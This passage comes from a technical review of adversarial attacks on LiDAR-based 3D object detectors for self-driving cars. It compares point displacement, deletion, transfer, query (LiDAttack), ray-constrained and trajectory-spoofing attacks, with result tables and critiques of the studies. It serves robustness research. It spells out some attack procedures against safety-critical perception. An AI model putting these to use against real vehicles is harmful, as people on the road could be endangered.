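| 40 | 54.36 (69) | 62.50 (70) | 35.84 (65) | 55.57 (79) | 24.36 (43) | 36.70 (57) |
| 60 | 48.01 (61) | 53.71 (60) | 31.97 (58) | 48.10 (68) | 19.14 (34) | 26.98 (42) |
| 100 | 40.97 (52) | 43.89 (49) | 28.46 (52) | 39.24 (56) | 15.75 (28) | 16.06 (25) |
| 150 | 34.05 (43) | 34.61 (39) | 22.79 (42) | 31.65 (45) | 11.95 (21) | 8.14 (13) |
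| 200 | 31.05 (39) | 28.01 (32) | 19.02 (35) | 26.64 (38) | 9.43 (17) | 3.66 (6) |

At small budgets, Point-GNN kept a larger share of its AP than PointRCNN in all three classes. This advantage disappeared for cars at a budget of 60 points and for cyclists at 100. For pedestrians, it shrank from 22 percentage points to 3 but never reversed.

With 200 points moved, both detectors found fewer than a quarter of the pedestrians and cyclists. The attack had less effect on objects close to the car. Hau and colleagues found it highly effective on small objects more than 11 m away, which have few points to lose.

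Point-GNN's AP on easy pedestrians was 73.74 both on clean scans and with 10 points moved, and its AP on easy cyclists was 85.69 in both cases. AP can stay the same when the boxes shift slightly, but exact equality is surprising when the attack has taken up to ten points from every object, and the result needs replication.

### A mismatch in the clean scores

The car columns may not be comparable, because the table probably gives bird's-eye AP for Point-GNN and 3D AP for PointRCNN. Bird's-eye AP is based only on the boxes' outlines on the ground. Shi and Rajkumar reported both measures for Point-GNN on moderate cars in the same validation scans: 78.34 in 3D and 88.31 in bird's-eye view. Hau and colleagues' clean figure of 88.82 is close to the bird's-eye one. Their figure for PointRCNN, 78.61, is almost identical to the 78.63 in 3D that Shi and colleagues reported for the same scans.

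This probably makes Point-GNN look better than it is, because bird's-eye AP ignores errors in a box's height. Shi and Rajkumar's test with fewer scan lines shows the size of the difference, since it reports both bird's-eye and 3D AP. With 32 of the 64 lines, Point-GNN kept 90% of its bird's-eye AP and 88% of its 3D AP on moderate cars. With 16 lines it kept 70% and 64%, and with 8 lines it kept 39% and 27%. The gap grew as lines were removed. If the removal attack has a similar effect, Point-GNN's advantage on cars at 10 points is smaller than the table suggests, and its disadvantage at 200 points is larger.

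KITTI's older AP formula may add some noise because it averages precision at only 11 recall levels, so a detector that narrowly misses one level can lose up to 9.1 percentage points of AP. PointRCNN's AP on easy cars fell by 9.6 percentage points when the attack moved 10 LiDAR points, and by only 2.3 more when it moved 40. The first drop looks like the loss of one recall level. The difference between 83% and 88% is therefore weak evidence.

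The differences are much larger for pedestrians and cyclists, at 22 and 30 percentage points when 10 LiDAR points are moved. The choice of measure also matters less for these classes. On KITTI's test set, Point-GNN's two AP figures differ by 3.3 percentage points for pedestrians and 3.8 for cyclists, compared with 9.7 for cars. A real advantage seems likely for these two classes when few LiDAR points are moved, though it may not come from the graph.

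### What could help Point-GNN at small budgets

Thinning the scan before building the graph may protect the graph when an attack displaces scattered points. The model for pedestrians and cyclists keeps one vertex for each occupied 20 cm cell, and a vertex disappears only if the attack empties its cell. Suppose an object has 100 points, five to a cell. If the attacker moves 10 of them at random, the chance of emptying a given cell is about 3 in a million. The chance rises to 3% with 50 points moved and 58% with 90. The object therefore keeps nearly all its vertices until the attacker moves a fairly large share of the points, and then loses them quickly, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

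Training may also have helped. Shi and Rajkumar randomly thinned the scans during training, so the same object produced slightly different vertices each time. The training cells were also twice as wide as the test cells, so a flat surface has about four times as many vertices in testing, and losing a few probably has little effect on detection.

Point-GNN's merged box is a median, so a few bad boxes hardly move it, but its confidence is less stable:

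$$z = (o + 1) \sum_k \mathrm{IoU}(m, b_k)\, d_k$$

Here $m$ is the merged box, $b_k$ are the overlapping boxes with class scores $d_k$, and $o$ is the fraction of the box's volume that its points span. For a cyclist with 20 vertices, each with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.9 with the merged box, $z$ is 24.3 when $o$ is 0.5. If the attack removes half the vertices and changes nothing else, $z$ falls to about 12. The box is still correct, but it now ranks below any false box scoring between 12 and 24, which lowers AP.

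This scoring rule could explain part of the steep decline at large budgets, especially for cyclists, who have few vertices. The displaced points could also contribute, because they form new vertices behind the object, and in the car model each vertex exchanges messages with all others within 4 m. PointRCNN's second stage uses only points within 1 m of the proposed box, so it excludes many of the displaced points.

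Hau and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations, because the two detectors differ in sampling, number of stages and box merging as well as in the graph. Deleting the chosen points instead of moving them would show how much harm the false points do. Replacing Point-GNN's merging and scoring with ordinary NMS would show how much those two steps contribute. On clean scans, this replacement lowers moderate car AP by only 1.4 points.

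### Graph classifiers

Gradient attacks on graph networks exist for single objects. They usually target DGCNN (Dynamic Graph Convolutional Neural Network), which links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features along the edges. Unlike Point-GNN, DGCNN rebuilds the graph from the learned features at each layer.

Naderi and colleagues deleted 100 or 200 of the 1,024 points from each ModelNet40 test object. They chose the points at random, by the gradient of the target network's loss, or by a formula that uses only the object's geometry. The table gives the percentage of objects that each network then misclassified.

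| Classifier | 100 at random | 100 by geometry | 100 by gradient | 200 by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 13.82 | 21.80 | 39.98 | 66.97 |
| PointNet++ | 11.67 | 17.49 | 19.72 | 38.17 |
| DGCNN | 10.23 | 22.07 | 25.46 | 43.47 |
| PointConv | 11.01 | 18.09 | 22.01 | 35.86 |

Naderi and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they seem to include objects that the network misclassifies even without an attack. PointConv, which applies a form of convolution to the points, misclassifies 11.5% of the clean objects, so deleting 100 random points did not measurably harm its performance. The useful comparison is between chosen and random points, and by that measure DGCNN is much more robust than PointNet but somewhat less robust than PointNet++, which has no graph network.

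Deleting the points chosen by the geometric formula harmed DGCNN nearly as much as deleting those chosen by the gradient. Much of DGCNN's weakness to deletion therefore seems to come from which parts of an object matter for recognising it, and less from anything peculiar to the network.

### Attacks that use a graph themselves

Some attacks have "graph" in their name because the attacker uses one. Hu, Liu and Hu, in *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks*, link each point to its 10 nearest neighbours and use the links to describe the object's shape by frequency. If $A$ is the matrix that records the links and $D$ is the diagonal matrix that counts them for each point, the eigenvectors of $L = D - A$ form the columns of a matrix $U$. The attack computes

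$$\hat P = U^\top P, \qquad P' = U(\hat P + \Delta)$$

where $P$ holds the original coordinates, $\hat P$ the frequency coefficients, $\Delta$ the perturbation and $P'$ the attacked coordinates. Low frequencies describe the rough shape and high ones the fine detail. In one example, an airplane with 1,024 points, the lowest 32 frequencies held almost 90% of the energy. The attack limits each change in proportion to the coefficient it alters, so that the object keeps its general shape, and uses the target's gradient to choose $\Delta$ over 500 iterations.

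Graph-based attacks can also work against models that do not use graphs. Hu and colleagues attacked PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and made all three assign a chosen wrong class every time. A later paper, *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022), takes the same approach and presents it as a way to avoid the outliers that ordinary point attacks leave behind. *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (2025) instead uses a graph for defence, to correct displaced boxes from several vehicles. None of these titles implies that a graph-based detector was attacked.

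Hu and colleagues tested four attacks on DGCNN using 250 objects and measured the total displacement each attack needed to succeed every time. The attacks needed 8% to 24% more displacement against DGCNN than against PointNet, but only 2% to 4% more than against PointNet++. Together with the deletion results, this suggests that DGCNN's graph gives it little or no extra protection over PointNet++.

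These displacements cannot be converted into centimetres. The transform preserves lengths, so an attack should have the same size in space and in frequency, but the two sizes reported for PointNet are 0.17 and 3.45.

Perturbations also transferred unevenly between models. Hu and colleagues found that perturbations computed on DGCNN fooled PointNet++ 84% of the time and PointNet 32% of the time. Perturbations computed on PointNet++ fooled DGCNN 31% of the time, and those computed on PointNet fooled it only 8% of the time. This may be partly because the attacks on DGCNN were slightly larger.

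### Graph convolution on indoor scenes

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested a setting a little closer to a street scene in *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*. They attacked ResGCN-28, a 28-block graph-convolution network that labels every point in a room as wall, chair, table and so on. Each scene in their indoor dataset, S3DIS, has 4,096 coloured points and 13 possible labels.

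On clean scenes, ResGCN-28 labels 85.90% of the points correctly. Xu and colleagues' main result is a fall to 6.75%, about the level of random guessing, but that attack changes only the points' colours, and LiDAR points have no colour. When Xu and colleagues moved the points instead, average accuracy fell to 16.49% under a version of PGD and to 27.63% under an attack that penalises the change without bounding it. These attacks moved an average of 73% and 99% of the points, respectively. Xu and colleagues measured them by the number of points moved, so it is unclear how far the points moved.

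Moving points was less effective than changing colours, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the graph. ResGCN-28 links each point to nearby points, and when the attack altered coordinates, over 88% of the points in these neighbourhoods changed. The gradient does not account for such changes, so they can undo part of the attack's intended effect. Accuracy still fell by well over half, so the unstable graph made the attack less predictable but did not make the network safe.

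Under the bounded colour attack, ResGCN-28 kept 42% accuracy and PointNet++ only 19%, but the changes were also larger on average for PointNet++ (18.3, against 6.5 for ResGCN-28), which limits the comparison. Under the unbounded colour attack, the accuracy of both models fell below 8%.

### How far the indirect evidence carries

These experiments show that gradient-based attacks can succeed through graph layers, but they are a poor guide to how much Point-GNN's AP would drop under perturbations of 5 or 10 cm.

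ModelNet40 objects are complete computer-generated shapes, with points spread evenly over the surface and no background. A LiDAR records only the near side of a car, sometimes with just a handful of points, and the detector has to find the car among road and buildings. A classifier uses all the points to assign a single label, so an attacker only has to change that label. Point-GNN predicts a box from each of many vertices on a nearby car, so an attacker has to corrupt enough of those boxes to change the detection.

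Indoor segmentation scenes include background, but they are far denser than driving scans, and the task doesn't involve fitting boxes to objects. Xu and colleagues also tested an outdoor dataset, but its scenes have over 100 million points each, too many for ResGCN-28, so they attacked only RandLA-Net, which relies on random sampling.

The models also build their graphs differently. ResGCN-28 links each point to its nearest neighbours, and a small movement can change which points those are, especially when the points are close together. Point-GNN links all vertices within a fixed radius, so a small movement can add or remove an edge only between vertices whose distance is already close to that radius. The 88% figure for ResGCN-28 is therefore weak evidence of how many edges an attack would change in Point-GNN.

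### The missing gradient attack on Point-GNN

No one appears to have published an attack on Point-GNN that uses gradients to compute small point displacements. Recent tests by Chandorkar and colleagues and by Gkillas and colleagues covered only detectors that use voxels or pillars. It is less certain that no one has run such an attack on a later graph-based detector.

The experiment looks feasible. Gkillas and colleagues' framework needs only a service that returns Point-GNN's predictions and the gradient of its loss, and Shi and Rajkumar have released the code for Point-GNN. On a 2016-era graphics card, building the graph for one scan took them 121 ms and running the network took 363 ms. At that speed, forty steps on all 3,769 validation scans would take about 20 hours, plus the time to compute the gradients.

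A fair test would use the same perturbation budgets as Zhang and colleagues, from 0.5 to 10 cm, and report 3D AP for both PointRCNN and Point-GNN. The attack should rebuild the graph after every step, as the detector would, and should try more than one loss. Point-GNN's training loss weights box errors by 10 and classification errors by 0.1, so an attacker who maximises it might use most of the budget to shift boxes when changing the class scores would be easier. The attack could also target the merged confidence $z$ directly.

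To measure what the graph contributes, testers could repeat the attack with the original edges held fixed, which would show the effect of edges that appear or vanish. Shi and Rajkumar have already trained versions with one round of message passing instead of three, and versions without the learned offset, so testers could also check whether either change makes the network easier or harder to attack.

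If Point-GNN kept about 14% of its mAP at 10 cm, as PointRCNN did, the graph would offer no obvious protection. A high score would be harder to interpret, because thinning the scan and selecting edges could both make the gradient misleading, much as re-voxelization did with SECOND. Testers would then need to try gradient-free searches and perturbations computed on PointRCNN before calling Point-GNN robust.

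## Attacks without access to the detector

An attacker without access to a detector's gradients can still transfer a perturbation from another model. The attacker can also use a query attack, sending altered scans to the target and keeping the alterations that help. Transfer tests also help in judging the white-box results, because a perturbation made on another model doesn't depend on the target's gradient, which misled PGD on SECOND.

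### Perturbations made on other models

Zhang and colleagues ran PGD with a 10 cm budget on each of their eight detectors and tested the attacked KITTI scans on the other seven. They also computed perturbations with detectors trained on Waymo and with a PointNet++ semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to every point. The table gives each target's mAP ratio in per cent for four perturbation sources.

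| Target | Target itself | PointRCNN | Segmentation network | Waymo-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80 | 49.77 | 48.09 | 84.03 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.24 | 58.47 | 59.95 | 54.62 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 52.59 | 47.43 | 64.10 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 59.69 | 61.72 | 66.34 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 50.65 | 43.20 | 78.12 |
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 81.29 | 80.23 | 90.69 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 55.52 | 62.15 | 37.07 |
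| PointRCNN | 14.44 | – | 56.88 | 40.60 |

SECOND kept only about half its mAP under perturbations made on PointRCNN, compared with 70.80% under the attack on SECOND itself. Perturbations made on the segmentation network, which was not trained to predict boxes, did slightly more damage than those made on PointRCNN. Voxel-RCNN and Part-A² show the same pattern. For PointRCNN, 3DSSD and PointPillars, attacks using the target's own gradients were by far the strongest.

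Perturbations transfer much better from some detectors than from others. Averaged over the other seven detectors, perturbations made on PointRCNN left 58% of the clean mAP and those made on 3DSSD left 63%. Those made on PDV, PointPillars and PV-RCNN left 68% to 72%, and those made on Voxel-RCNN, SECOND and Part-A² left 82% to 83%.

Perturbations made on PointPillars cut SECOND to 65.65%, lower than perturbations made on SECOND itself did. This result doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that perturbations made on PointPillars do little to other detectors. PointPillars is unusual only as a target, because no perturbation made on another KITTI-trained detector pushed it below 80%.

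### Why point-based detectors make good sources

The gradients of PointRCNN and 3DSSD reflect nearly all the shape information these networks use, while SECOND's reflects only the voxel averages. When an attacker moves points using PointRCNN's gradients, the points also end up in different voxels. This changes the features a voxel-based target computes, and the attack doesn't need a gradient through the voxel grid to cause that change.

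Another possible explanation is that any easily attacked model makes a good source. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) draws this conclusion from tests with adversarial objects, which are solid shapes added to the scene. The objects produced with the detector labelled VR, apparently Voxel-RCNN, transferred least well. Most of Zhang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. The exception is PointPillars, which PGD damages more than any other detector but which is only the fourth-best source.

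PGD starts from random displacements, so noise could cause part of the damage from any transferred perturbation. The transfer results include no comparison with random displacements of the same length, but the perturbations that transfer poorly give a rough upper limit on the effect of noise. SECOND still scored 77.36% under perturbations made on Part-A². If noise alone does no more harm than that, at least 27 percentage points of the damage from PointRCNN's perturbations come from their pattern.

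The segmentation results suggest that transfer doesn't require a shared architecture. Under perturbations made on a PointNet++ network, PointRCNN kept 56.88% of its mAP, more than SECOND, Part-A² or PV-RCNN did, even though its first stage is built from the same layers as PointNet++. The displacements may distort the shapes of objects in ways that affect many kinds of network.

Adding momentum (MI-FGM) made the segmentation attack stronger against all eight detectors. SECOND kept 41.92%, and the average over all eight was 51.77%, lower than the 54.99% from running MI-FGM with each detector's own gradients. Momentum probably keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the source model.

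In the Waymo test, Zhang and colleagues seem to have paired each target with a Waymo-trained version of the same detector. If so, sharing the target's architecture helped the attack more than sharing its training data for the two point-based detectors. PointRCNN fell to 40.60% and 3DSSD to 37.07%, while perturbations from other KITTI-trained detectors left both at 55% or higher. PointPillars kept 90.69%, so its extreme weakness under PGD seems to depend on the exact weights, and an attacker with only a similar PointPillars network may not be able to exploit it.

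These tests give the attacker considerable help. In some, the source and target detectors were both trained on KITTI. Zhang and colleagues say transfer is possible without the true boxes, but their attack's loss needs them. An attacker without the true boxes could try the source detector's predictions on the clean scan instead, which would probably work slightly less well.

### How much of the gap is left

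SECOND looks much less robust under transferred perturbations than under an attack on its own gradients. The lowest ratios that Zhang and colleagues report at 10 cm are 41.92% for SECOND, from MI-FGM on the segmentation network, and 14.44% for PointRCNN. These are 27 percentage points apart, compared with 56 under PGD on each detector's own gradients. About half of the apparent gap therefore came from a poor attack on SECOND. The true gap could be smaller still, because the transferred perturbations were not optimised against SECOND.

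The voxel-based SECOND and the point-based PointRCNN kept similar shares of their mAP when they faced the same perturbations. With perturbations generated on six detectors, SECOND kept 67% of its mAP on average and PointRCNN kept 64%. With perturbations generated on the segmentation network, point-based detectors kept more than voxel-based ones, with averages of 60% for the two point-based detectors and 54% for the four voxel-based detectors.

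Zhang and colleagues conclude from all their attacks that voxel-based detectors are generally more robust. The white-box and Waymo results support this, but both may share the same bias. If the Waymo attack on SECOND used another copy of SECOND as its source, that copy's gradient had the same blind spot. The fairer comparisons, in which both kinds of detector receive identical scans, show no consistent advantage for voxel-based detectors. But these comparisons use weaker attacks, and detectors that respond similarly to a weak attack may still differ in the worst case. An attacker with PointRCNN's weights can easily reach 14%, and there is no published equivalent for SECOND.

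### Transferring deletions and additions

Deletions transfer even more readily than displacements. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the damage depended much more on which detector was used to choose the points than on which detector was attacked. Deleting the 2% of points that were most important according to PDV's gradients reduced all eight detectors to between 44% and 53% of their clean mAP, while deletions chosen with PointRCNN's gradients left every detector at 65% or more.

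PointRCNN is weak against point deletion as well as changes in coordinates. Under PDV's deletions it kept 43.85%, the lowest of the eight detectors. It had kept 68.49%, the highest of the eight, under deletions chosen with its own gradients, but that score reflected a poor choice of points to delete.

Added points transferred less well, and those generated with most source detectors left most target detectors above 85%. PDV was again the exception, as points added using its gradients cut PointRCNN to 61.79% and SECOND to 71.30%. Both figures are lower than when those detectors were attacked directly. PDV uses the number of LiDAR points in a proposed box when it sets the box's confidence, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes it sensitive to deletions and additions. It may also make PDV's gradients more useful for finding where such changes do harm.

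### Searching with queries

An attacker who can query the target could estimate its gradient by shifting one coordinate at a time and recording the change in the output. A scan of 20,000 points has 60,000 coordinates, so one gradient would take about 60,000 queries. At 100 ms per scan, the speed that Yang and colleagues measured for PointRCNN, that is 100 minutes for a single step of PGD. Query attacks therefore need a cheaper kind of search or fewer coordinates to search over. (*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), by contrast, uses saliency to decide where to attack.)

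Random search can be more effective than a white-box attack. Gkillas and colleagues tested Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image, on LENet, a segmentation network that takes the scan as a range image. With 1,000 queries, it lowered LENet's mean IoU from 64.7% to 19.5%, while white-box PGD with the same budget lowered it to 38.3%. However, changing a pixel never moves it to a different place in the network's input, whereas moving a LiDAR point can put it in a different voxel.

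*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) is the query attack that researchers have tested most on 3D detectors. (A different group proposed IoU-S.) It searches for places to add between 5 and 40 points within 0.2 m of a target object. The paper calls these "perturbation points", but the attack leaves the existing points in place. With 10 added points, the search covers only 30 coordinates.

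The search keeps a population of 20 candidate sets of points and improves it over up to 1,000 generations:

1. For each candidate, build a solid object from the points, simulate a LiDAR scan of it and add the resulting points to the scene.
2. Run the detector and give the candidate a fitness score.
3. Choose parents at random, with a probability proportional to their fitness, and combine their coordinates.
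4. Change some of the coordinates at random, and carry the best candidates into the next generation.
5. Refine the population by simulated annealing, which tries small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The fitness score depends on what the detector now reports for the object. If $S$ is its confidence, then

$$f = \begin{cases} 1 - S & \text{if the class is still right} \\ (1 - S) + \dfrac{\alpha_1}{1 + d_1} + \dfrac{\beta_1}{1 + d_2} & \text{if the object is missed} \\ S + \dfrac{\alpha_2}{1 + d_1} + \dfrac{\beta_2}{1 + d_2} & \text{if the class is wrong} \end{cases}$$

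Here $d_1$ is the distance from the added points to the object, $d_2$ is the distance between the added points, and the other symbols are weights. At first the score depends only on the detector's confidence and rises as that confidence falls. A candidate that lowers a car's confidence to 0.5 scores 0.5, so it is 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as one that leaves the confidence at 0.8 and scores 0.2. Once the detector fails, the score also rewards points that lie close together and close to the object, which makes the adversarial object easier to build and harder to notice.

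Chen and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% in their summary and higher rates in their detailed results. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty.

| Detector | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 83 | 91 | 95 | 98 |
| PointPillars | 71 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| PV-RCNN++ | 32 | 73 | 87 | 91 |

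PointRCNN was the easiest to attack with 5 or 10 points. Its max pooling could be one reason, though PointPillars also takes a maximum over points. The results include no comparison with randomly placed points, so they don't show how much the search contributes.

### Two later tests of LiDAttack

Two studies from 2026 found much smaller effects.

| | Chen and colleagues | Gkillas and colleagues | Chandorkar and colleagues |
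|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | PointRCNN, PointPillars, PV-RCNN++ | SECOND | CenterPoint, FocalFormer3D, PillarNeSt, PointPillars |
| Data | KITTI, nuScenes, own scans | KITTI | nuScenes, Waymo |
| Measure | Share of attacks that succeed | mAP | AP and confidence |
| Main result | Up to 90% success, or more with many points | 25% of mAP lost | Typically under 2.6% of AP lost |

On nuScenes, Chandorkar and colleagues found that LiDAttack changed the four detectors' AP for cars by at most 0.3%. The largest loss was 2.6%, for FocalFormer3D on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks.

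The studies' different definitions of success explain only a little of this difference. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector reports the right class with a confidence below its default threshold, or a wrong class with a confidence above it. Chandorkar and colleagues count a wrong class, or the right class with a confidence below 0.15. Suppose an attack lowers a car's confidence from 0.60 to 0.25, and the detector's default threshold is 0.3. The attack succeeds by the first definition and fails by the second. AP might not change if few false boxes have confidences between 0.25 and 0.60.

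Chandorkar and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 for four other attacks, which increased the average success rate by 4 to 6 percentage points, for example from 70.2% to 74.2% when the attack moved points. An effect of this size is far too small to explain the difference between success rates of 2% and 90%.

They also argue that earlier studies ignore falls in confidence and inflate success rates by counting objects that the detector had already missed on the clean scan. The first criticism doesn't apply to LiDAttack, which counts low confidence as a success. The second may apply, but the effect would be small. Without any attack, PointRCNN misidentified 8% of the objects of moderate difficulty in Chen and colleagues' tests. If all of these were among the 91% counted as successes, removing them would leave 83 successes in every 92 attempts, or 90%.

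Under LiDAttack, the average confidence for cars on nuScenes rose by 0.1% to 2.0% for all four detectors, so looking only at AP does not overlook a drop in confidence.

AP could fall only slightly despite successful attacks if Chandorkar and colleagues attacked only a few objects and computed AP over all of them. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if 90% of attacks removed a car, an AP loss of 0.1% would mean that the researchers had attacked only about one car in 900.

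PointPillars on nuScenes is the only combination of detector and dataset that both studies tested. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 74% to 100% for cars, depending on the difficulty and the number of points. Chandorkar and colleagues report a 0.0% loss of AP under LiDAttack. They used a different network, a PointPillars they trained themselves, which had a clean mAP of 35.9%, compared with 46.6% in the earlier study. But their network was clearly vulnerable to added points, since it lost 85.4% of its car AP when IoU-S used gradients to add them, so its result under LiDAttack probably reflects a weak search.

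Several differences in the search could have weakened the attack in the re-test. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the detectors' resistance to the failure of a "universal noise pattern", whereas Chen and colleagues describe LiDAttack as searching for new points for every object. If the re-test reused one pattern across many objects, we would expect it to do far less damage, though "universal noise pattern" may just be loose wording. The original description of LiDAttack is also inconsistent, because the printed annealing rule always accepts a candidate with lower fitness when the search needs the opposite. Anyone who implemented the printed rule would get a worse attack, although Chen and colleagues have published their code.

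Gkillas and colleagues tested a version of the attack, and their result falls in between. They allowed 20 added points within 0.5 m of each target's box and at most 1,000 queries per target. SECOND's mAP fell from 70.43 to 52.51, which is 75% of its clean value. White-box attacks that added 300 points per scan left it at 65% to 72%, so the black-box search did nearly as much harm, but an attack that removed 90% of all objects would have cut mAP much further. The original search may use 20,000 queries even before the annealing, so the limit of 1,000 could explain part of the difference.

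The three results can't all be right as general statements about LiDAttack or black-box attacks, but they are compatible if LiDAttack's strength depends heavily on the number of queries and on fitting the points to each object. Either way, Chandorkar and colleagues' claim of robustness to black-box attacks is too broad, because they tested only one such attack and Zhang and colleagues had already shown that transferred perturbations can halve SECOND's mAP.

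For point-based detectors, the high success rates remain unconfirmed because neither later study attacked PointRCNN or 3DSSD. LiDAttack also doesn't show what a query attack could achieve by moving existing points. The best black-box evidence on moving points comes from transfer attacks, where PointRCNN lost 43% to 59% of its mAP to perturbations from the strongest source models, made without using its weights.

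## Tests under sensor constraints and in the physical world

Most of the attacks so far edit the scan data directly and can move a point in any direction. A real LiDAR measures distances along a fixed set of rays, so it could never return many of the altered scans. Some attacks stay within the sensor's limits, but most of these add objects or remove whole groups of points. Those changes are much larger than a displacement of 10 cm, so their success is weak evidence that small perturbations would also work.

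### What a LiDAR could return

In the simplest LiDAR model, each ray records at most one return. An attacker who alters that return can change its distance but not its direction. Because of occlusion, a new point on a ray replaces the return from whatever the ray would otherwise have hit. An attacker who sends false echoes can alter only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, as Hau and colleagues assumed in their removal attack.

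To see what an attacker loses when only the range can change, let $u$ be the unit vector along a point's ray and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the point. To first order, the largest possible increase in the loss is

$$\epsilon \|g\| \ \text{ for free movement}, \qquad \epsilon\, |g \cdot u| \ \text{ for movement along the ray}$$

The point in the earlier PGD example had a gradient of $(2, -1, 2)$ per metre along the forward, left and upward axes. Suppose it lies straight ahead of the sensor and at the same height, so that $u = (1, 0, 0)$. If it can move 10 cm in any direction, the best displacement is 6.7 cm forwards, 3.3 cm to the right and 6.7 cm up, which raises the loss by about 0.3. If only the range can change, the best displacement is 10 cm forwards, which raises the loss by 0.2. If the gradient were vertical, changing the range would not raise the loss.

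If gradients point in random directions, $|g \cdot u|$ is on average half of $\|g\|$. A 10 cm attack along the rays would then be about as strong as a 5 cm attack in any direction, which removed 45% of PointRCNN's mAP. This is a rough estimate, because the detectors are far from linear over 10 cm and real gradients may favour some directions.

The target's shape also matters. When a car is straight ahead and facing the same way as the sensor, changes in range move its points along its length. A correctly sized box can shift 68 cm in that direction before its IoU falls to 0.7, but only 29 cm sideways.

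Running PGD on PointRCNN with points moving only along their rays would test the estimate without hardware, but none of the studies below did this. Using a realistic simulator doesn't by itself restrict points to their rays. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* took its scans from CARLA's simulated LiDAR but let every point move freely by up to 10 cm.

### Attacks confined to the rays

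In 2022, Yang, Cheng and colleagues built the ray model into a white-box attack on PointPillars and SECOND (*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*). The attack adds fewer than 100 points within an angle of 10° without moving existing ones. It describes each new point by a distance and two angles, and uses the gradient to change only the distance. To hide an object, the attack places points in the space above it, where the object can't block them. To create a false object, it places points on empty road 10 m ahead.

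The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on KITTI scans, with 100 objects or scenes per class.

| Goal and detector | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide, PointPillars | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Hide, SECOND | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| Create, PointPillars | 22 | 42 | 29 |
| Create, SECOND | 99 | 99 | 18 |

It was harder to hide objects from SECOND than from PointPillars, but much easier to make SECOND report pedestrians and cyclists that weren't there. Yang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that points above an object do more harm in PointPillars because they share a vertical column with the object's own points. They attribute the low success in creating false cars to the adversarial points' starting positions, which filled the whole box, whereas a real car returns points only from its surface.

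The experiment shows that a strong attack can respect ray directions. However, the printed algorithm adds the new points to the clean scan without deleting background points on the same rays, so some rays could have two returns, which violates the model. The attack also isn't a small perturbation, because the new points can lie anywhere along their rays within the target area. The experiment did not include a point-based detector.

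*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) moves or deletes existing points. It divides the region around each object into vertical slices 1° wide, called frustums, and uses integrated gradients to find the slices that most affect the detector's output. To compute integrated gradients, it moves an object's points in steps from a reference position to their true positions and adds up the gradients along the way. It combines the results from thousands of scenes into one saliency map per class. The attack then needs only this map and no new gradients from the target detector.

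On nuScenes, altering the 20 most important slices hid 96.55% of the cars 5 to 8 m away that PointPillars had detected. Two earlier removal attacks, which You and colleagues re-created digitally, hid 78.29% and 73.47% with the same number of slices. For pedestrians on KITTI, altering three slices hid 97.00%, compared with about 74% for the earlier attacks.

Shifting the points in a slice along their rays had almost the same effect as deleting them, so the damage seems to come from the points' absence from the object rather than from their new positions. A small number of slices can also cover most of the target. Five slices hid 94.5% of cars about 25 m away, but a car seen from behind at that distance is less than 4° wide.

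Attacks on SECOND succeeded more often with the map made with PointPillars (94.84%) than with SECOND's own map (88.12%). This fits the transfer results for small displacements, where SECOND's own gradient was also a poor guide. All the tests were digital, and You and colleagues did not attack PointRCNN, 3DSSD or a graph-based detector.

### Errors in the vehicle's trajectory

An attacker can move points off their rays by altering the vehicle's estimated motion. A spinning LiDAR moves with the car during each sweep. At 30 m/s, a sensor that turns 20 times a second travels 1.5 m per sweep. Software corrects the resulting distortion using an estimate of the vehicle's position at each moment, so an error in the estimate misplaces points throughout the scene.

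*Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) simulated trajectory errors on nuScenes. It divided each sweep into 100 packets and gave every packet its own error in position, orientation or both. The position error could reach 10 cm along each axis. The corrected points are a differentiable function of the trajectory, so PGD can search for the most harmful errors.

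This is one of the few tests in this section to attack a point-based detector, PointRCNN. The table gives AP for easy cars at an IoU of 0.7. The AP on clean scans was 47.44. The random noise had a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit.

| What changes | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each point separately | 30.09 | 16.42 |
| Vehicle position | 17.00 | 11.72 |
| Vehicle position, smooth over time | – | 12.51 |
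| Vehicle orientation | 12.30 | 2.35 |
| Position and orientation | 5.66 | 0.19 |

Random noise in the full trajectory removed 88% of the AP, so most of the damage did not require an attacker to choose the errors. Moving whole packets at random also did more damage than moving points independently. A packet covers 3.6°, so a car seen side-on at 10 m consists of about six slices, which position errors shift relative to one another. The points in a slice move together, so their errors do not average out as independent noise partly does among neighbouring points.

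The smooth attack used only 12 parameters, the coefficients of one cubic polynomial per axis, but did nearly as much damage as an attack with a separate position error for each packet. An attack can therefore be effective without controlling each point individually.

The orientation attacks can move points much farther than 10 cm. They can change each entry of a rotation matrix by 0.01, which can shift a point that is 30 m straight ahead by 30 cm along each axis, or about 52 cm in total. Because the attack limits each entry separately, the altered matrix need not be a true rotation, and some of these distortions may not correspond to any possible trajectory.

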